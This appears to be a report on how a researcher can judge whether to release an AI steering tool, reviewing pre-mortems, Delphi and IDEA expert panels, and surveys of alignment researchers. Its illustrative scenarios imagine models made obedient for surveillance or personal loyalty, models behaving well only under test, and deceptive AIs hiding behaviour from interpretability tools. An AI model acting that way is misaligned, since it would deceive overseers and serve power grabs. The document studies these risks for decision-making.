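For the first round, she adds to the prompt that a small group has seized power with the help of obedient AI. One adviser might write that a security ministry used the tool to remove a model's objections to mass surveillance. Another might write that a company's leaders used it to make their models loyal to them personally, and no longer needed the cooperation of employees who would have refused.

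In the second round, she instead adds that AI systems have escaped human control. An adviser might write that companies used the tool to fix every fault they could see, then released their models sooner with the hidden faults still in them. Or the tool might have made models behave well in tests without changing how they behaved elsewhere, so regulators relaxed. All five advisers thought the tool would do good if seizure of power was not the main danger, so this round is the most likely to turn up something they haven't considered.

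A remedy from one round needs checking against the other round. Keeping the tool on the researcher's own server would let her cut off a careless company's access, but a government could order her to hand over the server. Sharing the tool only with the largest AI companies would keep it from most criminals, but would give it to some of the organisations best placed to seize power.

No trial has tested a prompt like this on an alignment project. The closest evidence comes from *Farsight* (2024), a study of software that helps people foresee the harms of AI products. According to *RiskLens* (2026), the software finds reports of past incidents that resemble what the user is building and lets the user explore possible harms and whom they might affect.

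Participants in the *Farsight* study first listed harms that an email summariser might cause. They then used the Farsight software, a lighter version of it or a written guide to consider the harms of a different product. Afterwards, they listed the harms of an article summariser without help. People who had used either version of the software foresaw more harms on their own than before, though the harms were no more likely or severe on average. Some also began to consider deliberate misuse, or harms from a product that works as intended, such as students using it to cheat on homework.

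The researcher's prompt asks about that last kind of harm, so it is encouraging that people can learn to look for it. But the software showed them real incidents, and a prompt alone may be less effective. She could attach two or three real cases, such as the use of refusal training for censorship, which Ball and Hackemann describe.

### Why a pre-mortem favours stopping

A pre-mortem tends to lower confidence in a plan whether or not the plan is good. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) reviews experiments in which people became more confident that a possibility was true after explaining or imagining it. People who are treating a possibility as true look for evidence that fits it and neglect the alternatives. An adviser who spends ten minutes explaining how the tool led to a dictatorship will probably think a dictatorship more likely afterwards, even if he has learned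 nothing new.

Lowering confidence may usefully correct a researcher who is too fond of her project. It does harm if her confidence was about right, or if she was already too nervous about being blamed. The trials don't distinguish these cases, because none of them gave some people a good plan and others a bad one to see whether the pre-mortem lowered confidence more in the bad plan.

For the steering tool, the advisers' median probability that seizure of power is the main danger was only about three percentage points below the level at which release stops being worthwhile, given their median values. If the exercise alone raised that probability by five points, the result would be reversed.

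The number of reasons a group lists doesn't show whether a project would do harm either. Almost any group can think of thirty ways a project might do harm, so dropping a project whenever the list looks long is close to a veto rule.

### The mirror exercise

The obvious remedy is to have the same advisers suppose that stopping was the mistake:

> It is twenty years from now. The author shelved the tool, and nobody ever used it. The world is worse off than it would have been if she had released it. Write down how that happened.

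This also needs a round for each threat model. If AI systems have escaped human control, an adviser might write that safety researchers spent three years building something similar and finished too late. If a small group has seized power, an adviser might write that a government had already built its own version in secret, and that outsiders never got the chance to learn from a published tool how to detect such steering.

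The best evidence for pairing the two exercises comes from *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995). In the first of its three experiments, 307 students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one. They then judged whether a taste for risk goes with success in the job, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative relationship) to 13 (strongly positive), with 7 for no relationship. Before judging, some students had to explain why one particular relationship might exist, and others had to explain two different relationships in turn.

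| What students explained first | Average judgment |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.24 |
| Why the relationship might be negative | 5.87 |
| Why it might be positive | 10.12 |
| Any two different relationships | 8.24 to 8.93 |

Students who explained one possibility moved about two points towards it. Explaining a second moved them back to roughly the same position as students who had explained nothing, regardless of the order.

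But the students who explained nothing were also wrong. Hirt and Markman had written the case files so that risk had no connection with success, which makes 7 the correct answer. Pairing removed the bias that the exercise had introduced, but not the bias the students already had. The researcher can therefore expect the mirror exercise to give her reasons on both sides without much distorting her advisers' judgment, but not to make that judgment more accurate.

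Explaining why there might be no relationship worked as well as explaining the opposite relationship, so advisers could also be asked to suppose that the tool made no difference. In their third experiment, Hirt and Markman found that the plausibility of the alternative affected how well the method worked, so a far-fetched story about the harm from shelving the tool may not offset a convincing one about the harm from releasing it.

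Farnam Street, a website on decision-making, describes a version of the pre-mortem in which half the group explains an imagined disaster and the other half an imagined triumph. This yields reasons of both kinds, but each person explains only one outcome, so the two halves may end up disagreeing more. Having every adviser do both exercises would be safer.

Imagining that a plan succeeded may also do little to offset the effect of imagining that it failed. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott had 53 students assess a university's plan for dealing with a security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than students given an unrelated task. Those who imagined that it had succeeded didn't differ significantly from the unrelated-task group, though the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. The mirror exercise avoids this mismatch because both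 of its prompts ask people to explain a mistake, but nobody has tested that pair of prompts.

In a second experiment with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between people who did a pre-mortem alone and those who did one in a group. The researcher's five advisers could therefore probably do theirs separately by email, which would also prevent the first to speak from influencing the rest.

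A different exercise may reduce overconfidence without pushing people towards either answer. Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015), in *Known Unknowns*, had people answer general-knowledge questions and rate how sure they were of their answers. Before giving these ratings, some people listed reasons why another answer might be right, and others listed relevant things they didn't know. Listing unknowns reduced overconfidence more than listing reasons did, and it lowered confidence only on subjects where people had been overconfident. No trial has shown that the pre-mortem is selective in this way.

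For the steering tool, the unknowns might include whether governments already have something similar and whether a model stays steered after further training. The researcher could find out some of these before she decides. But Walters and colleagues could check every answer to their questions, so they could tell who was overconfident. The method might be less selective when nobody knows this.

Each adviser needs forty minutes to do two ten-minute exercises for each of two threat models. That is too much to ask before a few weeks of private work, but reasonable before an irreversible release. The researcher should collect the advisers' estimates before the first exercise and after the fourth, because an average taken halfway through would be biased by whichever exercise came first. If an adviser's estimate has changed a lot, she can ask him which reason changed it. If he names one he hadn't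 thought of before, he has probably learned something. Otherwise, he may only have spent too long imagining a catastrophe.

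## Studies of Delphi panels and related methods

In the early 1950s, the US Air Force paid for a study at the RAND Corporation called Project Delphi. According to *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel*, its researchers used a series of questionnaires to seek agreement among military experts about which American industrial sites Russia might attack. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* credits the method to Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and Ted Gordon, who meant it for questions on which nobody had numerical data. One such question is whether a steering tool would do more good than harm.

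The Delphi method has four features: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical summary. *Individuals vs. BARD* explains that anonymity limits the influence of powerful or dogmatic people. The repeated rounds let people change their minds, and a facilitator controls the feedback by sending everyone the same digest of the answers and reasons.

*Making better decisions in groups* lists problems with live discussion that this procedure avoids. People in a meeting compete for speaking time, interrupt one another's thinking, worry about what others think of them and defend positions they have already taken. They may also settle too early on one small part of the problem.

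### Delphi against averaging and open discussion

Rowe and Wright's *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999) is still the main review of the method's accuracy. They counted the studies in which Delphi groups did better or worse than ordinary discussion groups, and than "statistical groups", in which people never interact and the experimenter combines their separate estimates.

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
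|---|---|---|---|
| Combining separate estimates | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Open discussion | 5 | 1 | 2 |

If Delphi were no better than combining separate estimates, it would win at least 12 of 14 decided comparisons only about 0.6% of the time. If it were no better than open discussion, it would win at least five of six about 11% of the time, so that result is much less secure. Neither count measures how large the improvement was.

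Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures, so a researcher probably loses little by using another structured way of collecting private answers. They also warn that the typical laboratory Delphi differs from the original idea in important ways, which makes its results hard to generalise. The journal's *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* adds that validation studies are few and often leave out the relevant conditions.

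Like the experiments on advice, these comparisons rely on questions with known answers.

### Learning or conformity

When a panel's estimates converge, its members may have learned something, or they may just dislike being the odd one out. Anonymity removes some of the pressure to conform, but a member can still see how many others disagree with her.

Convergence alone doesn't make a group's average more accurate. Suppose the researcher's five advisers put the probability of threat model A at 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 90%. If they see the mean of 46% and each move a third of the way towards it, the gap between the highest and lowest answers shrinks from 70 points to 47, but the mean is still 46%. The mean gets more accurate only if the people further from the truth move more than the others.

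Rowe and Wright's first comparison is therefore indirect evidence of learning. If panel members had only moved towards the group's mean, Delphi would have done no better than averaging their first answers. But a facilitator may report the median instead, and moving towards the median changes the mean. With the same five advisers, the mean would fall from 46% to 44%. This could make the result more accurate when one extreme answer has distorted the mean, even if nobody has learned anything.

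There is a little direct evidence that experts can resist a wrong answer presented with reasons. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified along with their rationales. He objected to all three. But he was only one expert, reviewing figures in his own field, and there is far more data on cybersecurity than on which AI catastrophe is most likely.

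### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol grew out of requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity decisions. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes the protocol's steps in enough detail for others to follow.

The first step is to investigate. Experts check that they understand the question, look for evidence and answer alone. They may talk to anyone except the other members of the panel. If the answer is a quantity, each expert gives four numbers:

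1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. a best guess
4. how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the first two.

The order matters because people who start with a best guess tend to anchor on it. Asking for the extremes first makes people think about evidence on both sides. The word "plausible" discourages useless limits, such as 0 and 1 for a probability.

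The fourth question lets the analyst convert everyone's range to the same confidence level. For example, an adviser might guess that 40 organisations would adopt the steering tool within two years, and be 60% confident that the number would fall between 20 and 100. To convert this to an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives roughly 13 to 120. Hemming and colleagues cite research showing that people are less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level and the analyst adjusts the range afterwards.

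The protocol omits the fourth question when people are estimating the probability of a single event, because they find it hard to say how confident they are in a probability. The researcher would use this shorter version to ask about threat model A.

In the second step, the experts discuss a chart of everyone's answers, labelled with codenames. The facilitator picks out answers that differ sharply and asks what could make the true value that high or that low. The discussion is meant to help the experts share evidence, test arguments and check whether they read the question the same way, and they don't have to agree. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that adding one such discussion to a standard Delphi makes the answers more accurate.

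The experts then estimate again, privately. The analyst combines these second answers, usually by taking the mean of the low, best and high values separately. Hemming and colleagues prefer this method because it is quick and easy to explain, but acknowledge that two large comparisons found it performed poorly against a more complex one.

Their worked example is about the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, every expert's best guess was 0.5 or less, except for one expert, codenamed LouLou, whose guess was so high that it raised the group's mean to 10.16. After the discussion, LouLou and two others changed their answers, and the mean fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

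Hemming and colleagues would remove an outlier only if it is clearly impossible, and would otherwise have the group find out why the expert gave it. But the example makes the discussion look more effective than it was, because the first-round median was already 0.5 or lower and most of the improvement came from one person correcting one number.

The guide also advises on whom to invite. Experience, publications and peer recommendations help find candidates but predict the accuracy of their judgments very poorly. Past performance on similar questions is the best predictor, but records of it are rarely available. Hemming and colleagues therefore look for people who understand the question and differ from one another. They aim for 10 to 20, though the gains from adding people are small beyond 6 to 12.

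The protocol is reserved for questions of fact. A researcher can use it to ask who would misuse her tool and how often, but not to settle how bad a dictatorship would be compared with an AI takeover.

### Using IDEA to estimate risks from AI

Murray and colleagues used the protocol to estimate how much language models add to the risk of cyberattacks. They divided an attack scenario into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the probability of success at each stage and the damage done. For each of these, they showed the experts a benchmark task and asked them to suppose it was the hardest one a model could reliably solve. The experts then estimated, for instance, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop a certain kind of malware, and repeated this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty.

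The experts first practise forecasting, and people with strong forecasting records question their reasoning during the discussion. One attack scenario can take a month of part-time work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion paper, describes a two-round study with nine cybersecurity experts. Each expert had to give 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, for a single ransomware scenario.

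Asking who would use the steering tool, and for what, similarly splits the decision about releasing it into parts. But Murray and colleagues warn that experts may imagine different mechanisms for each part, so the combined estimates don't describe a coherent scenario. Narrow questions can also leave out routes to harm that an expert would have allowed for in a single overall judgment.

To save experts' time, Murray and colleagues also tried a simulated panel, in which one language model played five cybersecurity specialists. Its estimates followed the same trend as those of one of two human groups. When they gave it two similar benchmarks, its estimates of how much a model would help attackers differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. This shows that the simulated panel is consistent, but its estimates could still be wrong. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) mentions an earlier study in which simulated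 ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's ratings and had a positive bias. The researcher should count a simulated panel as one adviser, as with repeated answers from one chatbot.

### What 272 experts thought about AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran the largest Delphi study of AI risks so far, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and questioned them in three monthly rounds from September to November 2025. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI systems pursuing their own goals, and mostly rated only those they knew about. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

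To rate severity, each expert distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparably bad, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. They also rated who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it.

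In the later rounds, the experts saw histograms of everyone's ratings, the anonymous comments and a summary of those comments. Their earlier answers were already filled in, which saved time but may have discouraged changes.

On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-driven concentration of power at 18% if nothing changes and 11% with precautions. For AI systems pursuing their own goals, they put it at about 17%, or 9% with precautions. These risks are close to the two that divide the researcher's advisers, but the similar estimates don't help her choose between them, because partly different groups of experts rated each risk. "Concentration of power" also included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, as well as anything like a coup.

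The experts' estimates also varied widely around the averages. Most experts expected substantial harm, but they differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe. Even after three rounds of feedback, they disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities, concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. So they were furthest apart on some of the questions that matter most to a project whose overall effect is disputed.

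Saeri and colleagues counted a rating of vulnerability or responsibility as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and most were exactly at the median. Of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% met this standard, compared with only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

Saeri and colleagues call the disagreement about vulnerability "largely empirical", because better evidence could in principle show who is exposed to a risk. They call the disagreement about responsibility "largely normative". For example, more data wouldn't settle whether a company that rents out computing power should be held responsible for what its customers' AI systems do, because that depends on how much blame attaches to indirect causes. They suggest that other methods, such as having opponents design research together, might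 resolve some disagreements that a Delphi panel only exposes.

The study also shows how an unclear question can make ratings hard to interpret. The experts couldn't agree on what it meant to rate harm to AI systems on a scale designed for harm to people, so Saeri and colleagues left those results out of their main charts. They also described "pragmatic" precautions only briefly, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. A researcher who asks about "releasing the tool" without saying to whom, or with what restrictions, would have the same problem.

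The experts may also have been atypical. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 20% took part, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues.

### A panel built to expose disagreement

A *policy Delphi* is a version of the method for questions that have no single correct answer. It aims to bring out the full range of opinions and the assumptions behind them. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a policy Delphi run in 2024 on how Europe should govern AI. The researchers invited 203 experts. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 answered the second. Only 12 answered both, so the panel had 29 members in total.

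Ojanen and colleagues departed from the usual method in two ways. They let new people join in the second round, and they didn't show the panel detailed first-round results or ask anyone to revise an answer. This brought in more opinions and left room for new questions, but we can't tell from the study whether members would have changed their minds after reading one another's reasons.

The first questionnaire asked separately how likely and how desirable various developments were. For instance, 86% of the experts wanted strong global institutions for governing AI by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought they were likely. A single question about whether the experts "supported" such institutions would have mixed up the two judgments, as a yes/no vote on the steering tool does.

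Ojanen and colleagues designed the study to find disagreement, but they found more consensus than they expected. Some of it probably reflects who took part. The panel strongly rejected industry self-regulation, but only two people from industry answered the first questionnaire and only one answered the second. Experts who gave similar ratings for the overall risk from AI also explained in their written comments that they were worried about different things, some about harm to society in the near future and others about threats to human survival.

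Neither team asked its panel whether a particular research project would help or harm. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which precautions would work or what side effects they might have, and Ojanen and colleagues asked about public policy. The two studies show that people with different views of AI will take part in a Delphi and explain their answers, but they don't show that a panel can correctly judge whether a steering tool should exist.

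### A panel one researcher could run in a week

A full IDEA exercise usually takes two to six weeks once the questions are ready, partly because it can include 20 or 30 questions. The researcher has far fewer, so a week should be enough if her advisers set aside time in advance. Nobody has tested a panel this small and fast on an alignment project, so the method below is adapted from the published ones.

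She needs five to nine advisers, chosen for their threat models. With seven, she might invite two who mainly fear that AI systems will escape human control, two who mainly fear a seizure of power, two who worry most about criminals or about companies racing each other, and one who doubts that any of these is likely. A critic of the project can help her fill any gaps.

As with a pre-mortem, someone other than the researcher should run the panel. According to OTexts' *The Delphi method*, panel members never meet, so they depend on the facilitator for important information. If the researcher who wrote the tool were the facilitator, she would also know who had criticised her work, and her friends on the panel would be aware of this.

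The brief should fit on one page. It describes what the tool does, what people can already do without it, and the options of full release, restricted release and shelving. It also gives the time horizon and the same scale of values as before, but leaves out the researcher's own opinion. Hemming and colleagues recommend that at least two knowledgeable people, ideally from outside the panel, check the questions for ambiguity. The researcher should have this check done before the week begins.

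| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday | The facilitator sends out the brief and answers questions about its meaning |
| Tuesday | Advisers send in private estimates with reasons |
| Wednesday | The facilitator sends everyone a chart of the estimates and all the reasons, under codenames |
| Thursday | Advisers question one another in writing, through the facilitator |
| Friday | Advisers send in second private estimates and say what changed their minds |
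| Weekend | The researcher combines the second estimates and sends the panel the result |

Each adviser gives a lowest, highest and best estimate for each of five things: the probability of threat model A, and the value of full release and of restricted release if A is true and if it is false. The brief should also invite conditions, such as "only if users can't remove the access controls". *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) criticises Delphi and similar methods for losing such conditions when they combine experts' answers.

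A panel judging a disputed project should discuss the separate estimates behind its verdict instead of the verdict itself. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* reports an experiment in which 160 people estimated quantities by breaking each problem into parts. Groups of four who did this together were more accurate than people who did it alone.

Besides choosing the rule for combining answers, the researcher should fix the number of rounds beforehand. Otherwise she may be tempted to add a third round when she dislikes the result of the second. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that the most common mistake in Delphi papers is presenting agreement among experts as evidence that something works. If six of her seven advisers favour release, she should report this as their opinion and not announce that a panel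 found the tool safe.

### When one answer is far from the rest

The facilitator sends everyone the reasons for any extreme answer, favourable or hostile. How much that answer then affects the result depends on whether other panellists change theirs. Using the median of the second-round totals is a simple way to do this.

In the earlier example with five advisers, the median stays at +0.6 if nobody changes an estimate. If the first three are persuaded by the fifth adviser's reasons and raise their probabilities of A to 0.5, the median falls to −0.5 and the panel opposes release, even though their estimates are still far from his.

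The others may also change their answers because they feel outnumbered or trust a confident tone, so the facilitator uses the second form to ask what changed their minds. If an adviser writes only that she seemed to disagree with the group, the facilitator should ask whether she wants to go back to her first answer.

The researcher should still read the reasons for an extreme answer that nobody else adopts, in case they describe a harm large and irreversible enough to justify a delay on its own.

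### Cost and dropout

A panel of seven advisers takes about ten and a half hours of their combined time if each spends 45 minutes on the first estimates, 30 minutes on the discussion and 15 minutes on the second estimates. The facilitator might need another day. Like the full set of pre-mortem exercises, a panel is worth that much time only before a step that is hard to undo.

Some advisers won't finish. In Saeri and colleagues' study, 79% of the experts completed all three rounds. If each adviser independently had a 79% chance of finishing, at least five of seven would finish 83% of the time. If the researcher invited only five, all of them would finish 31% of the time. In Ojanen and colleagues' study, only 55% of the people who answered the first questionnaire answered the second, though that study didn't depend on keeping the same members.

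In a small panel, one person leaving can change the result. An adviser who strongly opposes the tool may decide that the exercise is a formality and stop replying, and the panel will then look more favourable than it was. Hemming and colleagues exclude dropouts from the final result. For a panel of seven, the researcher should calculate the result both without the missing adviser and with his first estimates. If the two results differ on whether to release the tool, she should telephone him before doing anything else.

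### Briefs too sensitive to circulate

For some projects, advisers who learn enough from a brief to judge the danger would also learn how to cause it. Each adviser becomes another person who could release the method alone, so consultation can worsen the unilateralist's curse. Even a careful adviser could leak the brief by accident, for example by losing a laptop. If each of nine advisers independently had a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 17%.

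Often the panel doesn't need to know the method. The researcher can describe what the tool does, how much skill and money it takes to use, and how it compares with what is already public, then ask the advisers to suppose that such a tool exists. One trusted person who has seen the code can confirm that the description is accurate. The answers will be less reliable if the danger lies in a technical detail that the description leaves out, so that person should also look for omitted details that might change an adviser's estimate.

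The panel's reasons can be sensitive too. An adviser's detailed explanation of how a criminal would use the tool could serve as instructions, and a Delphi normally sends such comments to the whole panel. The facilitator should read every comment before passing it on, replace dangerous details with a general description and check with the adviser that the new version still conveys the argument. Hemming and colleagues also recommend codenames, encrypted folders, a fixed date for deleting the data and permission from the owners of any unpublished information. In a field where most people know one another, a distinctive argument may identify an adviser despite the codename. The facilitator can offer to paraphrase the comments of anyone who is worried about this.

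If even a general description of the work would reveal too much, the researcher shouldn't run a panel. She can instead show the work to one or two people who already handle dangerous research, and wait for their replies before releasing it.

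## Surveys that ask whether research helps or harms

One peer told the researcher not to release her steering tool, but a panel of seven is too small to show whether that view is common. A survey can show this if it lets respondents answer that the tool would do harm. Several recent surveys of AI researchers did not offer an answer of that kind.

### What surveys have asked

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (May 2024) reports the views of about 125 grant-funded alignment researchers. A later post from the company, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, adds that about 70% of them disagreed, somewhat or strongly, that alignment research should not be done if it has "some probability" of also advancing capabilities. About 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals.

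The respondents also predicted what their colleagues would say, and wrongly expected them to see the two kinds of work as incompatible. This counts against the suggestion by Bostrom and colleagues that someone who can't hold a vote should imagine one, because a researcher who had imagined this vote would probably have got the result wrong. She would have done better at guessing which research directions her colleagues favoured, since the respondents predicted those accurately.

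AE Studio scored its ratings of research directions from −2 to +2, with −2 meaning "very unpromising". A negative score doesn't necessarily mean that a respondent expected harm, because people also call work unpromising when they think it would only waste money.

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) ranks 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, using ratings from 53 experts. To rate an area's importance, experts said how far they agreed that solving its core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses. An expert who thought an area useless and one who thought it dangerous would both have chosen the lowest answer, "strongly disagree", because the statement was only about whether the area would reduce the risk significantly. The statement also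 assumed that the research would succeed, so the ratings omit any harm that half-successful work might do.

The experts then rated whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress, and O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score. If an area does harm, faster progress increases the harm, but the formula would still rank the area higher.

The survey's top-ranked area, forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow, had an average importance of 5 out of 5 from three ratings. One respondent worried that the capabilities such research would enable might cancel its safety benefits. The rating scales couldn't record this doubt about whether the research would help or harm overall.

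The interviewers for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked people which research direction or other activity would reduce existential risk the most, and then whether it could backfire. But this only covers the harm that people see in the work they think would help most.

In 2026 Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, ran two rounds of polls on disputed questions in alignment. In the first round, reported in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (2026), Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward asked whether research into the suffering of digital minds is tractable enough to work on. One respondent worried that such work could backfire, and didn't know whether to count this against its scope or its tractability. Tidmarsh replied that CaML would count it as low tractability. But research can be easy to make progress on and still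 backfire, so the poll needed a separate question about that risk.

Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) ran the second round in July for *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*. One statement was that benchmarks will become useless because models can tell when someone is testing them. A voter commented that benchmarks could easily end up doing net harm by giving a false sense of security. Another statement was that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, and CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* reports that 84% of voters agreed. This is a forecast about the tools, so a person who agrees with it may want much more interpretability research, or may think the research harmful because it reassures people falsely.

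### Familiarity with the arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics. Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. That statement is closer to an accusation of harm, but it combines two claims, and someone who wants AI development to slow down might agree with the first and see that as a benefit.

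Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety, including scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. People who knew more about instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as self-preservation, were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

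Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature, but people may also read it because they are already worried. The survey included a small experiment in which participants read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Their opinions barely changed, and there was no clear effect. A short passage is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments.

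Surveying only people who know the safety literature could bias the result towards releasing the steering tool. Field found two clusters of belief, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent, and people in the first cluster knew less of the literature. Someone who thinks AI is controllable may worry more about who controls it. One of Field's respondents wrote that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", which is close to the case against the steering tool. The researcher should therefore include people who know less of the literature, ask everyone how well they know the arguments, and report the groups separately.

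### Why a principle doesn't settle a project

Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019, and a strong majority thought that institutions should review work for possible harms before publishing it. People who support such reviews can still disagree about whether any given paper would be harmful.

AE Studio's 70% is no more useful for judging a single project. The statement those researchers rejected refers to "some probability", which could mean one in a million, so a person can reject it and still oppose most projects that might advance capabilities. More than 60% of the same researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. If about 70% rejected the ban on risky alignment work, at least about 30% must hold both views. AE Studio suggests they think capabilities research is moving too fast for alignment work to add much to it. That is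 plausible, but others may think alignment work does add something and is worth the risk.

AE Studio's statement also concerns only one kind of harm. The researcher's advisers disagree mainly about a different one, whether somebody will use her tool to seize power, and a respondent could reject the statement without having an opinion on that.

People can agree about what a method does and still disagree about whether it helps or harms. An *alignment tax* is the performance, time or money given up to make a system aligned. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models both safer and more useful, which is why the leading companies adopted it, and that researchers should look for more methods like it. Guest and colleagues list the same commercial success among the ways safety research can do harm. A survey that asked only whether this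 method made models more useful would not reveal this disagreement.

AE Studio's results also date from early 2024, and AI has changed a lot since then. The company itself called for a more precise follow-up.

### A questionnaire for the steering tool

The researcher can write a better question because she has one project to ask about. Respondents first read the same one-page brief as a Delphi panel would, and then answer questions such as these:

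> Compare two versions of the next 20 years. In one, the author puts the tool's code online for anyone to use. In the other, she never releases it, though someone else may build something similar.
>
> 1. How likely is it that the main route to an AI catastrophe in that time is a person, company or government using obedient AI to seize power? (0 to 100%, or "cannot say")
> 2. Suppose it is the main route. Would releasing the code make the world better or worse? (better / worse / no real difference / cannot say)
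> 3. If you chose "better" or "worse", how large is the effect? Count the good done by one solid, ordinary alignment paper as 1. (any number above zero, or "cannot say")
> 4. Now suppose it is not the main route, and answer questions 2 and 3 again.
> 5. Overall, would releasing the code make the world better or worse? (better / worse / no real difference / cannot say)
> 6. What percentage of respondents do you expect to answer "worse" to question 5?
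> 7. How much of your own work involves steering AI models? (none / some / most)
> 8. How well do you know the main arguments about AI catastrophe? (not at all / a little / well)
> 9. What is the main reason for your answers?

If she is also considering restricted release, she repeats questions 2 to 5 for that version.

An answer of "worse" followed by 8 is recorded as −8, so respondents can give negative scores without typing a minus sign. She can combine each person's conditional answers as she did for her five advisers, then compare the result with that person's answer to question 5. If someone's combined answers favour release but he answers "worse" overall, he has misread a question or is worried about something the questions left out, and his answer to question 9 may show which.

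A survey needs separate questions for whether the tool would help or harm and by how much, because a person may be confident that it would do harm but have no idea how much. It also needs separate answer options for "no real difference" and "cannot say". CaML used a single 11-point scale and concedes that it couldn't distinguish people who were neutral from those who were unsure.

The opening instructions specify what respondents should compare the release with. In one of CaML's polls, on whether AI safety researchers neglect non-human suffering, people who agreed tended to compare the attention researchers give it with the moral stakes, while those who disagreed compared it with the attention everyone else gives it. Both groups could have been right, because they were making different comparisons.

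Unclear terms caused similar problems in the July round. One voter changed an answer "quite a lot" after a comment explained what the question meant. Another said his answers to many questions could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions, and that he would put very little weight on the results. Woodward replied that extra detail may make a poll less accessible. That is true of a poll covering 15 subjects, but describing a single tool takes only one page. O'Brien and colleagues tested their survey on a few experts, one at a time, and clarified the rating scales and descriptions as a result. The researcher could do the same with two or three people, asking them to explain each answer as they give it.

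A survey can also find out indirectly whether experts expect harm. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study rated each risk with and without precautions, and MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* displays the change in green if the precautions help and red if they don't. The researcher could likewise ask for the probability of an AI catastrophe with her tool and without it, and subtract, so that nobody would have to tell a colleague that her work is harmful. But one tool might change the probability by a thousandth of a percentage point, and few people can give estimates that fine, so asking directly whether the tool would help or harm is probably better here.

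### Reporting a split result

An average can hide the most important thing about the answers. Suppose that 40 people respond, in one of three ways:

| Answers | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 say +3 and 20 say −3 | 0 | 3 |
| All 40 say "no real difference" | 0 | 0 |
| 5 say +3, 5 say −3 and 30 cannot say | 0 | 3 |

In the first case, everyone thinks the tool matters and half think it would do harm. The researcher should look at the respondents' conditional answers. If both camps think the tool helps under one threat model and harms under the other, they disagree about which threat model is right, and a restricted release may suit both. If they disagree even under the same threat model, she needs to find out what each camp thinks people would do with the tool.

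In the second case the tool hardly matters, and she could spend her time on something better. In the third, reporting that opinion is evenly divided would be misleading, because most of the people she asked don't know. A panel that shares evidence might help them decide, but a larger survey would probably just find more people who don't know.

CaML reports the average and standard deviation for its polls, but the standard deviation can't distinguish the first case from the third, or two camps from a general scatter. It asked a panel of 14 researchers whether work on *s-risks*, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, is more important at the margin than work on existential risk. Their answers averaged +1.2 on a scale from −5 to +5, with a standard deviation of 3.2. Two equal camps at about +4.4 and −2 would produce those figures, and so would answers scattered over most of the scale.

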